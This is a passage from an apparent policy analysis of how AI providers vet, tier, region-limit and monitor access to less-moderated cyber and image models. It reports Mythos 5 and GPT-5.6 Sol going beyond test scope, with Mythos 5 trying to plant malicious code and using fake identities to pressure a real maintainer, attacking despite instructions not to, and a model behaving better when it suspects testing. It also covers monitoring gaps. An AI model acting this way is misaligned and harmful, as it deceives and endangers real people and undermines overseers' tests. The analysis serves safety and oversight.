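Approved companies create a similar risk. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was that a group of hobbyists had done so easily.

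Criminals already sell stolen access to AI models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports findings from the security firm Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group. Attackers steal passwords or access keys, sometimes from code that companies have published by mistake, and run models on the victim's account. One service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs.

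Even a company that doesn't use AI can be a victim. In several incidents, attackers switched on model services that the company had never activated. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar case, in which hackers used a leaked AWS administrator key to subscribe to models.

These cases concern model access in general, not configurations that a provider had approved a customer to use. But approval normally attaches to an account, so a thief who takes over an approved account would probably get the less-moderated configuration too. On AWS, for example, a stolen administrator key might give the thief access to a less-moderated Nova deployment if the victim had one.

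Account theft could easily matter more than the malicious applicants who slip past the check. If thieves took over 1% of the 792 honest customers' accounts in a year, they would hold about eight accounts, compared with the one held by the malicious customer who passed. Malicious users would then control just over 1% of the approved accounts, about the same as the share of original applicants who were malicious.

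Customers can reduce the risk with measures the researchers recommend, such as stronger login checks, spending caps and keys that work only for particular models. A provider could make some of these a condition of approval. Spending caps would be the least effective of these against a careful thief, because someone who wants only a few answers that the standard model refuses to give would add little to the bill. In one case, by contrast, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and any customer would notice the cost of that.

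### Harm that nobody intended

Vetting mostly screens for bad intentions, but a customer with good intentions can still cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is about as trustworthy a customer as a provider could have. Developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers so it can measure what a model can do.

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with the classifiers off and internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs. In 10 of them a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43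 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that vigilant people had stopped them. AISI shut the runs down within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

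AISI would have passed every check described above. It is a real organisation with close ties to the developers, it was using the models for the purpose it had given them, and nobody there wanted to attack anyone.

The set-up was part of the problem. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the model wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going outside the exercise. But the model also went outside the exercise in runs where it had what it needed. AISI had not told the models to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed those instructions.

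Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but not enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's October report, recreated the attack in simulation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the notes Mythos 5 was working from, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, with the same notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

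Five other models also often attacked in cases where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm. A seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. The researchers suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour may not carry over fully to real work.

Besides the July incident, Anthropic has investigated others in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude's cyber safeguards were off in those tests too.

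AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but the October experiments also ran with the cyber classifiers off, so they don't show how much difference the classifiers would have made. AISI also stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Ordinary approved customers keep more safeguards and may never give a model open internet access, so one run in five is a poor estimate of how often the behaviour would occur with them.

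AISI is tightening control over what its test systems can reach online, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. These remedies have little to do with who the customer is. Before approving a customer whose models will act by themselves, a provider could ask about the same things, including what the model can reach, who is watching it, and how quickly it can be stopped.

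## Access tiers for cybersecurity work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic divide approved cybersecurity customers into access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and blocked uses. They do this because a single allowlist gives every approved customer the same permissions, so the provider has to vet all of them for the riskiest use it allows. Most security work is less risky, such as analysing malware, looking for flaws in a team's own code and checking that patches work. Only some teams attack running systems to test their defences.

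### What grading changes

The example in the previous section had 1,000 applicants, ten of them malicious, and a check that stopped 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejected 20% of the honest ones. Now suppose only 90 of the 990 honest applicants need the riskiest permissions. The provider keeps the strict check for an upper tier and adds a lower tier with a lighter check, which stops half of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones. Applicants who pass only the lighter check get the lower tier. All ten malicious applicants ask for the upper tier.

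| | Single list | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers with the riskiest permissions | 792 | 72 |
| Malicious customers with the riskiest permissions | 1 | 1 |
| Honest customers with the lower tier only | None | 819 |
| Malicious customers with the lower tier only | None | 4 |
| Honest applicants who get nothing | 198 | 99 |

With these illustrative numbers, two tiers leave half as many honest applicants without any access as a single list does, and far fewer accounts are worth stealing. If thieves hijacked 1% of the honest accounts with the riskiest permissions each year, they would get about eight under the single list and fewer than one under two tiers.

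Tiers have two drawbacks. Four malicious customers now hold the lower tier, so its remaining blocks have to work. The upper tier also has a higher share of malicious customers than the single list did. One in 73 is malicious, or about 1.4%, compared with 1% of applicants, because every malicious applicant wants the top tier and few honest ones do. A provider that adds tiers probably needs a stricter check for the top tier than it would have used for a single list.

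The case for graded access also depends on a small reduction in blocking being enough for most customers. OpenAI says its middle level can handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report how often customers at that level still have requests blocked.

### Trusted Access for Cyber in May 2026

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels when the company described it in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT‑5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals from classifiers. The third level was GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive rather than more capable and offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI recommended the second level to most teams.

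In OpenAI's side-by-side examples, the default model refuses to provide a working exploit for a published flaw. At the middle level, a verified defender can get the exploit and a vulnerable test system to try it on. The middle level refuses to use the exploit against a live system, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber accepts that request. The middle level also still blocks verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware, hiding inside a system and exploiting systems that belong to other people.

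The last of these is hard to enforce from the conversation alone. In the live-system example, the user names a target but offers no evidence of owning it, so GPT‑5.5‑Cyber's answer depends on vetting that OpenAI did earlier. OpenAI seems aware of the problem and wants more confidence about which systems people are targeting, and whether they have permission, before it broadens access.

From 1 June 2026, the company also required individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that protects accounts against phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Both measures reduce the risk of stolen accounts, though an attestation relies on the customer's word.

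OpenAI hoped that feedback from the preview's small set of partners would show where evaluation, verification or safeguards needed tightening. But the partner feedback it later reported acting on led to looser safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), security researchers kept running into refusals with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and the company trained the next model to refuse less. OpenAI may also have learned about misuse without publishing it. However, feedback from vetted professionals was always likely to support loosening, since they have little reason to report their own misuse.

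### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Daybreak, as the programme is now called, in the same month. In June it updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and the newsletter CyberMaterial reported that the new version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in one benchmark, up from 81.8% for the preview. Only about 30 partners could use the new version at first. The description of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber as more permissive but not much more capable therefore fits the May preview better than the June version.

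In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI recommends that most of these defenders start there. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trains specifically for cybersecurity. The first of these after the change was GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, built on the general-purpose GPT‑5.6 Sol.

The two tiers change different layers of moderation. In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack or bypassing a login.

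| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the automated checks around the model, but the model still refuses nearly all of these requests because of its training. Almost all of the gap between Blue and Red must therefore come from using a differently trained model. Blue was never meant to allow these requests. Its benefit should show up in routine work such as analysing malware, but OpenAI gives no comparable figure for that work.

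Red allows a good deal. One of OpenAI's August examples is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. A tester might need such a tool, but a thief could use it to get into someone's accounts. Of the models compared, only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber accepted the request.

OpenAI gives searching for weak points in production systems, the ones a business runs on, as an example of what GPT‑5.6 Sol refuses even under Blue, and says it trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to deal with such refusals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) got this backwards, reporting that customers can't use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber for this work.

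Red customers won't want the Red model for every task. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

OpenAI added some controls along with the new permissions. Since 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. The company also acknowledged that a model with fewer safeguards can cause harm through its own misbehaviour as well as through a user's misuse. It encourages, but doesn't require, customers of Codex, its coding agent, to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. The review mode could help more than a hardware key with the kind of accident that AISI had in July.

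The newest Red model is GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol under the same set-up. OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities as Critical under its own framework for dangerous abilities, one level above the High rating it gave GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Access is staged even within the top tier, starting with selected Red customers, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited initial release to concern that malicious users could supercharge cyberattacks with the model.

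OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard is meant to let the model carry out an attack the customer has authorised while keeping it away from everything else.

GPT‑6 Cyber is a security-tuned version of GPT‑6 Astra, which the public already uses. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was releasing Astra broadly while restricting some of its cyber capabilities. For models like these, users in different tiers have access to much the same underlying ability, so the differences between tiers have to come mostly from the safeguards.

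### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work, and that the new tiers let teams apply for the level that suits what they do. All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and the more restricted Mythos line. The current terms are these:

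| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

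An organisation that applies for a higher tier can use a lower one, if it qualifies for that tier, while its application is reviewed. With a single list, it would have had no access during the review.

Anthropic asks for more evidence for higher access tiers. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies evidence of recent work. Bell's startup had no similar way to qualify on Azure, where the stated obstacle was its commercial relationship with Microsoft. Individual penetration testers can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record is.

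Much of this evidence is hard to fake, because Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. But it is better evidence of skill than of good intentions, since a capable criminal could also find a flaw, report it and be credited for it.

Other reasons for refusal have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes.

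### Who gets the top tier

Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets, including flight systems, telecom networks and infrastructure for transfers between banks. Applicants have to show they are authorised to test such systems and explain which activities they can't do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an operator for this tier, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

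Asking what the lower tier prevents is useful because it tests need as well as trustworthiness. A reputable company with no use for the permissions doesn't get them, so there are fewer accounts to steal. But members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software, move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use. Some of the tier's first members may therefore never have had to show that they needed it.

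Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applications, and Anthropic says they are working to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic doesn't explain how they divide the review or what happens if they disagree.

### What stays blocked, and what members must do

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, election interference, and the extortion and denial-of-service attacks mentioned earlier. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that real-time blocks in Red Team Access still cover deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest cyber blocks but still has some.

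Safeguards outside cybersecurity, such as those for biology, also stay on in every tier. This makes sense because proof that someone can test a network doesn't show that they should get help with pathogens.

The security requirements address several of the failures described in the previous section. Defense Access members must use a second login step and replace their API keys, the codes that let software call a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login must resist phishing and long-lived keys are no longer allowed, so a key that someone published by mistake would soon stop working. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on what the organisation's systems can connect to. The connection limits are the most relevant to the failure at AISI, where the models could reach the open internet.

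Organisations attest to these controls, and Anthropic can enforce only some of them itself. For instance, a workspace with the wrong key settings stays inactive in its developer console, but Anthropic can't easily tell from the console whether a company has checked its employees' backgrounds.

The console also enforces the user limits. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The limits do more to protect each organisation than to prevent a leak from the programme as a whole. At the 1 in 1,000 chance per person used earlier, an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one leak, and one with 25 users has about 2.5%, but across 40 organisations with 75 users each, the chance would be about 95%.

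Members can't pass their access on freely either. Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, and a firm that wants to use Claude for clients has to apply again for each service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a member's customers prompt the model. If members follow these rules, unvetted people can't reach the model through a member's product, as they could reach a vetted charity's model through its chatbot.

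### Anthropic's test by tier

Anthropic tested how much each access tier relaxes its safeguards by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times. Pogorelec reports the results without access to any tier and with Defense Access, and Antipov (2026), in *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude*, adds those with Red Team Access.

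| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Antipov gives no figure for Specialized Access. It could not show fewer blocks on this benchmark, because Red Team Access already had none. Distinguishing the top two tiers would require harder cases, such as an attack on a simulated power grid.

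Most of the 46 blocks under Defense Access were probably correct, because the benchmark consists of attacks and Defense Access isn't meant for carrying them out. Like AWS's refusal rates for Nova, these blocks don't measure false refusals.

The four successes are more worrying, because Defense Access has the lightest vetting and the quickest review, and every attempt that wasn't blocked succeeded. An attacker who could keep trying might accept a low success rate, although a long series of blocks would stand out to anyone monitoring the account. The results also don't show how much help the model gave in the other 46 attempts before it was stopped. There were only ten challenges, so all four successes could have come from a single one that the classifiers handled badly.

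Anthropic's test measures what a member could do with each tier. It doesn't measure whether members misuse their access, because Anthropic chose the tasks and ran them itself. Misuse also depends on who the members are, so a few malicious customers could do harm in a tier that blocked 92% of attacks, while there might be no misuse in a tier that blocked nothing if its members were honest. Measuring misuse would require records of what members ask for and a way to tell authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

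OpenAI's completion rates have the same limitation. They also aren't comparable with Anthropic's success rates, since one test counts responses to requests and the other counts finished operations. In both tests, though, the defensive tier allows almost no offensive work, while the next tier allows far more.

The companies seem to set up their access tiers differently. Without its outer safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol still refused almost everything in OpenAI's test, so OpenAI needed another model for Red. Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attacks once the blocks were removed, which suggests that Anthropic relies more on classifiers to restrict the same model across tiers. If so, Anthropic can block one kind of request for one tier by adjusting a classifier. OpenAI would have to retrain its Red model or put a new filter around it.

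## Limits by region

A region limit can apply to the location of the server, the location of the user or the country where the customer is legally based. Providers enforce each kind differently. An analyst at a Ukrainian ministry who sends a prompt from Berlin to a server in Virginia could meet one limit and fail another.

### Where the servers are

The relaxed settings for Amazon's Nova models run only in Northern Virginia. A cloud region is a group of data centres with its own address for software to call, so a provider enforces this kind of limit by not installing the feature anywhere else. The limit is hard to get around because the other regions don't have the feature.

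However, the limit doesn't restrict users by country. An approved customer in Nairobi can normally send requests to Virginia with little noticeable delay. AWS names a server region for the Nova settings but doesn't say where users have to be. A post on Google's developer forum, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, comes from a children's platform in Turkey that was using Veo, Google's video model, through a US region. Google's system blocked the platform's request because of the safety settings for generating people and faces, not because of its location.

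Cloud features often start in one region because each region needs its own AI chips, installation and testing, and a company tends to begin where it has spare capacity. Google Cloud lists one version of Veo 3.1 as generally available but offers it in a single US region.

A server limit does exclude customers like the German hospital mentioned earlier, which has to keep its data in Europe. In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a developer said some clients needed models hosted in Canada. Google was about to retire what seemed to be its only image generator there, and the developer feared having to remove image generation for those clients. Customers with these obligations are no more likely than others to misuse a model, so a server limit is a poor way to keep out bad actors.

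### Where the user is

Google's rules for generating people depend on the user's location. Veo's personGeneration setting controls whether people may appear in a video. According to the Indonesian edition of Google's developer guide, *Membuat video dengan Veo 3.1 di Gemini API*, Veo 3 accepts only the value that allows adults in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Veo 2 also accepts a value that allows nobody, which is its default there.

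The rules for Gemini Omni Flash, a newer video model, depend more on where the material came from. Google lets users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK edit videos that the model generated, but not videos they uploaded. It also doesn't let them upload and edit images of minors. Google's safety filters also vary by region, so users outside Europe may get a less-moderated configuration without applying for it.

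Google's consumer app blocks video uploads for editing in those places and in some US states, according to *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. Google gives no reason, but a legal motive seems likely because privacy laws differ between US states.

To apply regional limits, a provider has to work out where the user is. Providers usually infer this from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but a user can hide it with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Providers can also check billing addresses or phone numbers, but these may not show the current location of someone who has moved or is travelling.

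When a customer's software calls a model, the provider may see only the location of the customer's server. The developer who posted *400 "User location is not supported for the API use"* had a server in Finland, where Google allowed use of its models, but Google's system began rejecting every request from it as coming from an unsupported location. Requests from the developer's own machine still worked. A company with a server in an allowed country could also pass on requests from users anywhere, and the provider would have to rely on the company to check where those users were.

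Even when the provider gets the location right, a regional rule can block requests it should allow. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, Basauri reported being unable to animate pictures of a headless bronze lion and a wig because Google's system classified them as people. A forum reply confirmed that the block in the affected regions covers human-like features even when the image contains no real person. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer in Sweden reported that Google's system had rejected the adults-only value, the only value Google's rules permit there.

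### Grok's location-based block

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of real women and children. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a researcher had already noticed in May 2025 that Grok would produce explicit images in response to requests such as "take off her clothes" on the social network X.

X first restricted image editing to paying users, but free users could easily avoid the restriction. TechSpot found that it stopped them only when they asked for an edit in a public reply to Grok. They could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

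X then announced two stricter rules, which DW quotes. Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, anywhere. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only where such images are illegal. Readers of the PBS headline *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* could easily think the editing rule also depended on location.

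Smartprix's *Grok Will No Longer Generate Bikini Images of Real People* reported that easy workarounds remained. But the location-based block would have a serious gap even if nobody used a VPN. It depends on where the user is, while the person in the image and its viewers can be anywhere. A user in a country where such images are legal could still generate one of a British woman and post it on X, where her colleagues could see it. The worldwide editing rule offers her more protection because it applies wherever the user is.

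### Where the customer is based or owned

RTÉ reported in September 2025 that Anthropic already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from its commercial services. Some got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese companies were using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to acquire US technology.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from barred countries, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argues that the law in such countries can force a company to share data or help intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also worries that these companies could use its models to improve their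 own. Neither concern depends on learning how customers misuse a model.

To enforce an ownership rule, a provider has to know who owns its customers, and company registers don't always show this. Indirect ownership is also hard to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of a London firm. The Chinese company controls the London firm through the Singapore firm, but its share is only 36% (60% of 60%). Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to count indirect stakes, though its broader test of control would probably cover the London firm. Owners can also change after approval, and a barred company could buy access through a reseller.

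Governments can impose similar restrictions, as the United States did in June 2026 with the export controls that Greenberg Traurig discusses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

A rule about customer identity can also widen access. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and the energy sector. *Ukraine is already on the front line* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that access is free and includes GPT‑5.6 Sol. Approved defenders get that model through the Daybreak Blue tier, so Ukraine may have received only that tier.

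OpenAI made the offer to a government, so the analyst in Berlin could presumably use Daybreak, while a private company in Kyiv would have to apply separately. The main risk is account theft, because attackers who already target Ukraine's networks have a strong reason to steal access to a model with fewer safeguards.

### When a region can serve as an experiment

A provider can use a regional release to gather evidence about misuse by turning the configuration on for users in one place, leaving it off elsewhere, and comparing misuse in the two. The comparison works best when the limit is based on where users are. Under a server limit, customers from many countries who want fewer refusals send their requests to the same region, so its traffic doesn't represent the people who live there. Under a customer limit, the provider may have picked a country for a reason that also affects misuse, such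 as a war.

The provider could then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the release region with the change elsewhere over the same period. These invented figures are confirmed cases of misuse per million requests:

| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release region | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Misuse rose by five cases per million requests in the release region, but it also rose by two where the configuration hadn't changed, perhaps because a new trick for fooling models was spreading. The estimated effect of the new configuration is therefore (9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 extra cases per million requests. A provider that looked only at the release region might attribute all five to the new configuration.

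Comparing only the levels after release, 9 and 6, gives the same answer here because both places started at 4. The method is more useful when they start at different levels. If misuse in the release region had risen from 6 to 11, the gap after release would be 5, but the estimated effect would still be 3.

The estimate depends on three assumptions.

The **parallel trends** assumption is that, without the release, misuse would have risen by the same amount in both regions. Nobody can observe this directly, but the provider can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. A new law can make this assumption false. If the release region banned sexualised images of real people in the month of the release, some users might stop making them, and the ban would hide part of the configuration's effect.

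**Equal monitoring.** The provider has to be equally good at finding misuse in both places, before and after the release. Suppose it normally catches half of all cases, so the true rate was 8 in both places before the release and rose to 12 elsewhere. If the provider watches the release region more closely after launch and catches three-quarters of cases there, its 9 confirmed cases also mean a true rate of 12. In that case, the configuration had no effect, and the estimate of three came entirely from better monitoring.

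Language can cause a similar error, because classifiers may work less well in the languages used outside the release region. If they detect every case in the release region but only half elsewhere, the true rise elsewhere was four rather than two, and the effect is one extra case rather than three. Differing laws can also change what counts as a case. An image may be illegal in one country and legal in another, so the provider needs one definition of misuse for both.

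**No spillover.** The release must not affect misuse elsewhere, which is hard to ensure when people outside the release region can use a VPN to reach the model. Suppose the two places have equal traffic, and one of the nine cases in the release region came from someone elsewhere who would otherwise have misused the standard model at home. Without the release, the rate elsewhere would have been 7, and so would the rate in the release region if trends were parallel. Local users there produced 8 cases, so the release caused one additional case among them. If the provider sorts users by billing address instead, cases that the release causes among foreign users raise the figure for elsewhere, which can make the estimated effect too small.

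The provider also needs a lot of traffic. With one million requests in each cell of the table, the estimate of three has a standard error of about 4.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Ten million requests per cell would reduce it to about 1.5, and 100 million to about 0.5. These figures assume that cases are independent, but one malicious customer can cause dozens, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

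Actual regional rollouts can be hard to use this way. The Decoder's *Google expands access to Veo 3, its viral new video model* reported that Google opened the model to 71 more countries about 100 hours after launch, leaving out the EU for the time being. Four days is little time for people to misuse a model, let alone for a provider to confirm the misuse. Digital Watch's *Google launches Veo 3 video for Gemini users globally* later put the total at more than 159 countries, which left far fewer places for comparison.

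Grok's location-based block looks more promising because it tightened the rules in some countries and not others. But X chose those countries based on their laws, and it announced the worldwide editing rule at the same time. The editing rule would cancel out of the comparison only if it reduced misuse by the same amount in both groups.

### Unequal access and weak predictions

Regional limits can leave defenders in some countries with weaker tools than attackers elsewhere, who may ignore the rules or use stolen accounts. Existing alliances also affect who hears about a model early. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed US agencies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) on GPT‑5.4‑Cyber soon after its limited release.

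Providers have reduced this inequality, but mainly by choosing more recipients themselves. OpenAI told Stan's readers that its cyber models already have users among defenders in several European countries, including Poland, Germany and France. The company's $1 billion for subsidised access and support also covers work outside the United States. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than fifteen countries, which still leaves out most of the world.

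These choices can also have commercial reasons. In InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said big technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly to get valuable data and intelligence. Data on Russian attacks would help OpenAI build better defences, but it wouldn't show how often approved users misuse Daybreak.

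Using a region as a test site also exposes its residents to harm first. If a provider releases a less-moderated image generator in one country, many of the people shown in abusive images will probably live there, and they never agreed to take part. A short trial with a quick way to report images would limit the harm, though it would leave less time to measure misuse.

Even a well-run trial in one region is weak evidence about others. An estimate of three extra cases per million reflects the users, languages, laws and criminal groups of the region where it was measured. The rate could be much higher in a country where classifiers work less well or organised fraud is more common. The provider can learn more from the kinds of misuse it finds than from the rate. If users in one country discover a prompt that gets past a classifier, people elsewhere can probably use it too. But finding no such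 prompt in Sweden does little to predict what people will try in Brazil. Trials in several very different countries would show how much the effect varies, but would also expose more people to the risk.

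## What the provider can monitor

In any staged rollout, including a regional trial, whether a provider detects misuse depends largely on what records it keeps and who may read them. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic differ on both.

### A flagged request on Azure

A company that trains moderators for social networks might get Microsoft's approval to turn off Azure's violence filter, then ask a model for fifty realistic threats to use in a course. The threats would reach the company, but Azure's abuse monitoring would presumably still cover the request, because changing that monitoring requires a separate approval.

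According to Microsoft, classifiers label the prompt and the response by type of harm and severity. Another part of the system looks for patterns in the customer's use and gives higher scores to frequent or severe harmful content and to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A single request for threats might score low, but the same request every day for a month would probably score much higher, whether the company was running courses or harassing people.

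Microsoft may then sample the flagged material for review. An AI model normally reviews the sample, and the monitoring system doesn't store the material it reviews. If the model's assessment is too uncertain, or the model isn't available, a Microsoft employee may review the material instead. Employees can open only prompts and responses that the system has already flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They must look up individual requests by number, on secured computers, after a manager approves.

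When a customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. This depends on where the model is deployed, so a German company that deploys in Virginia doesn't get European reviewers. For deployments it labels "Global", Microsoft may process a request in another part of the world, but it keeps the monitoring records in the geography the customer chose.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. The training company could describe its course, and Microsoft could compare that explanation with what its reviewer had read. Microsoft can suspend or terminate the customer's access if the abuse is severe or repeated, or if the customer fails to deal with it.

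Microsoft designed the system to find recurring behaviour, so it is weaker against a customer who needs only one harmful answer. Sampling also leaves some flagged requests without further review.

### Automated monitoring on Amazon

Amazon's system for customised Nova models has no human reviewers. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers models that customers build from Nova and run on SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting machine-learning models. Classifiers label prompts and responses with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS looks for recurring behaviour in the results. SageMaker doesn't store the prompts or responses. When the system finds a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer about it, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or won't comply.

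The relaxed Nova settings run on Bedrock instead, where much the same rules apply. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out all human review and said the classifiers might also run on models customised through Bedrock. AWS has since added exceptions, none of which covers Nova. It keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models, and all traffic from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days.

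AWS therefore has no transcripts of an approved Nova customer's use, though it may store and review images in which its system detects apparent child sexual abuse material. Neither version mentions the relaxed settings by name, but the conclusion follows because AWS delivers them as a custom model on Bedrock.

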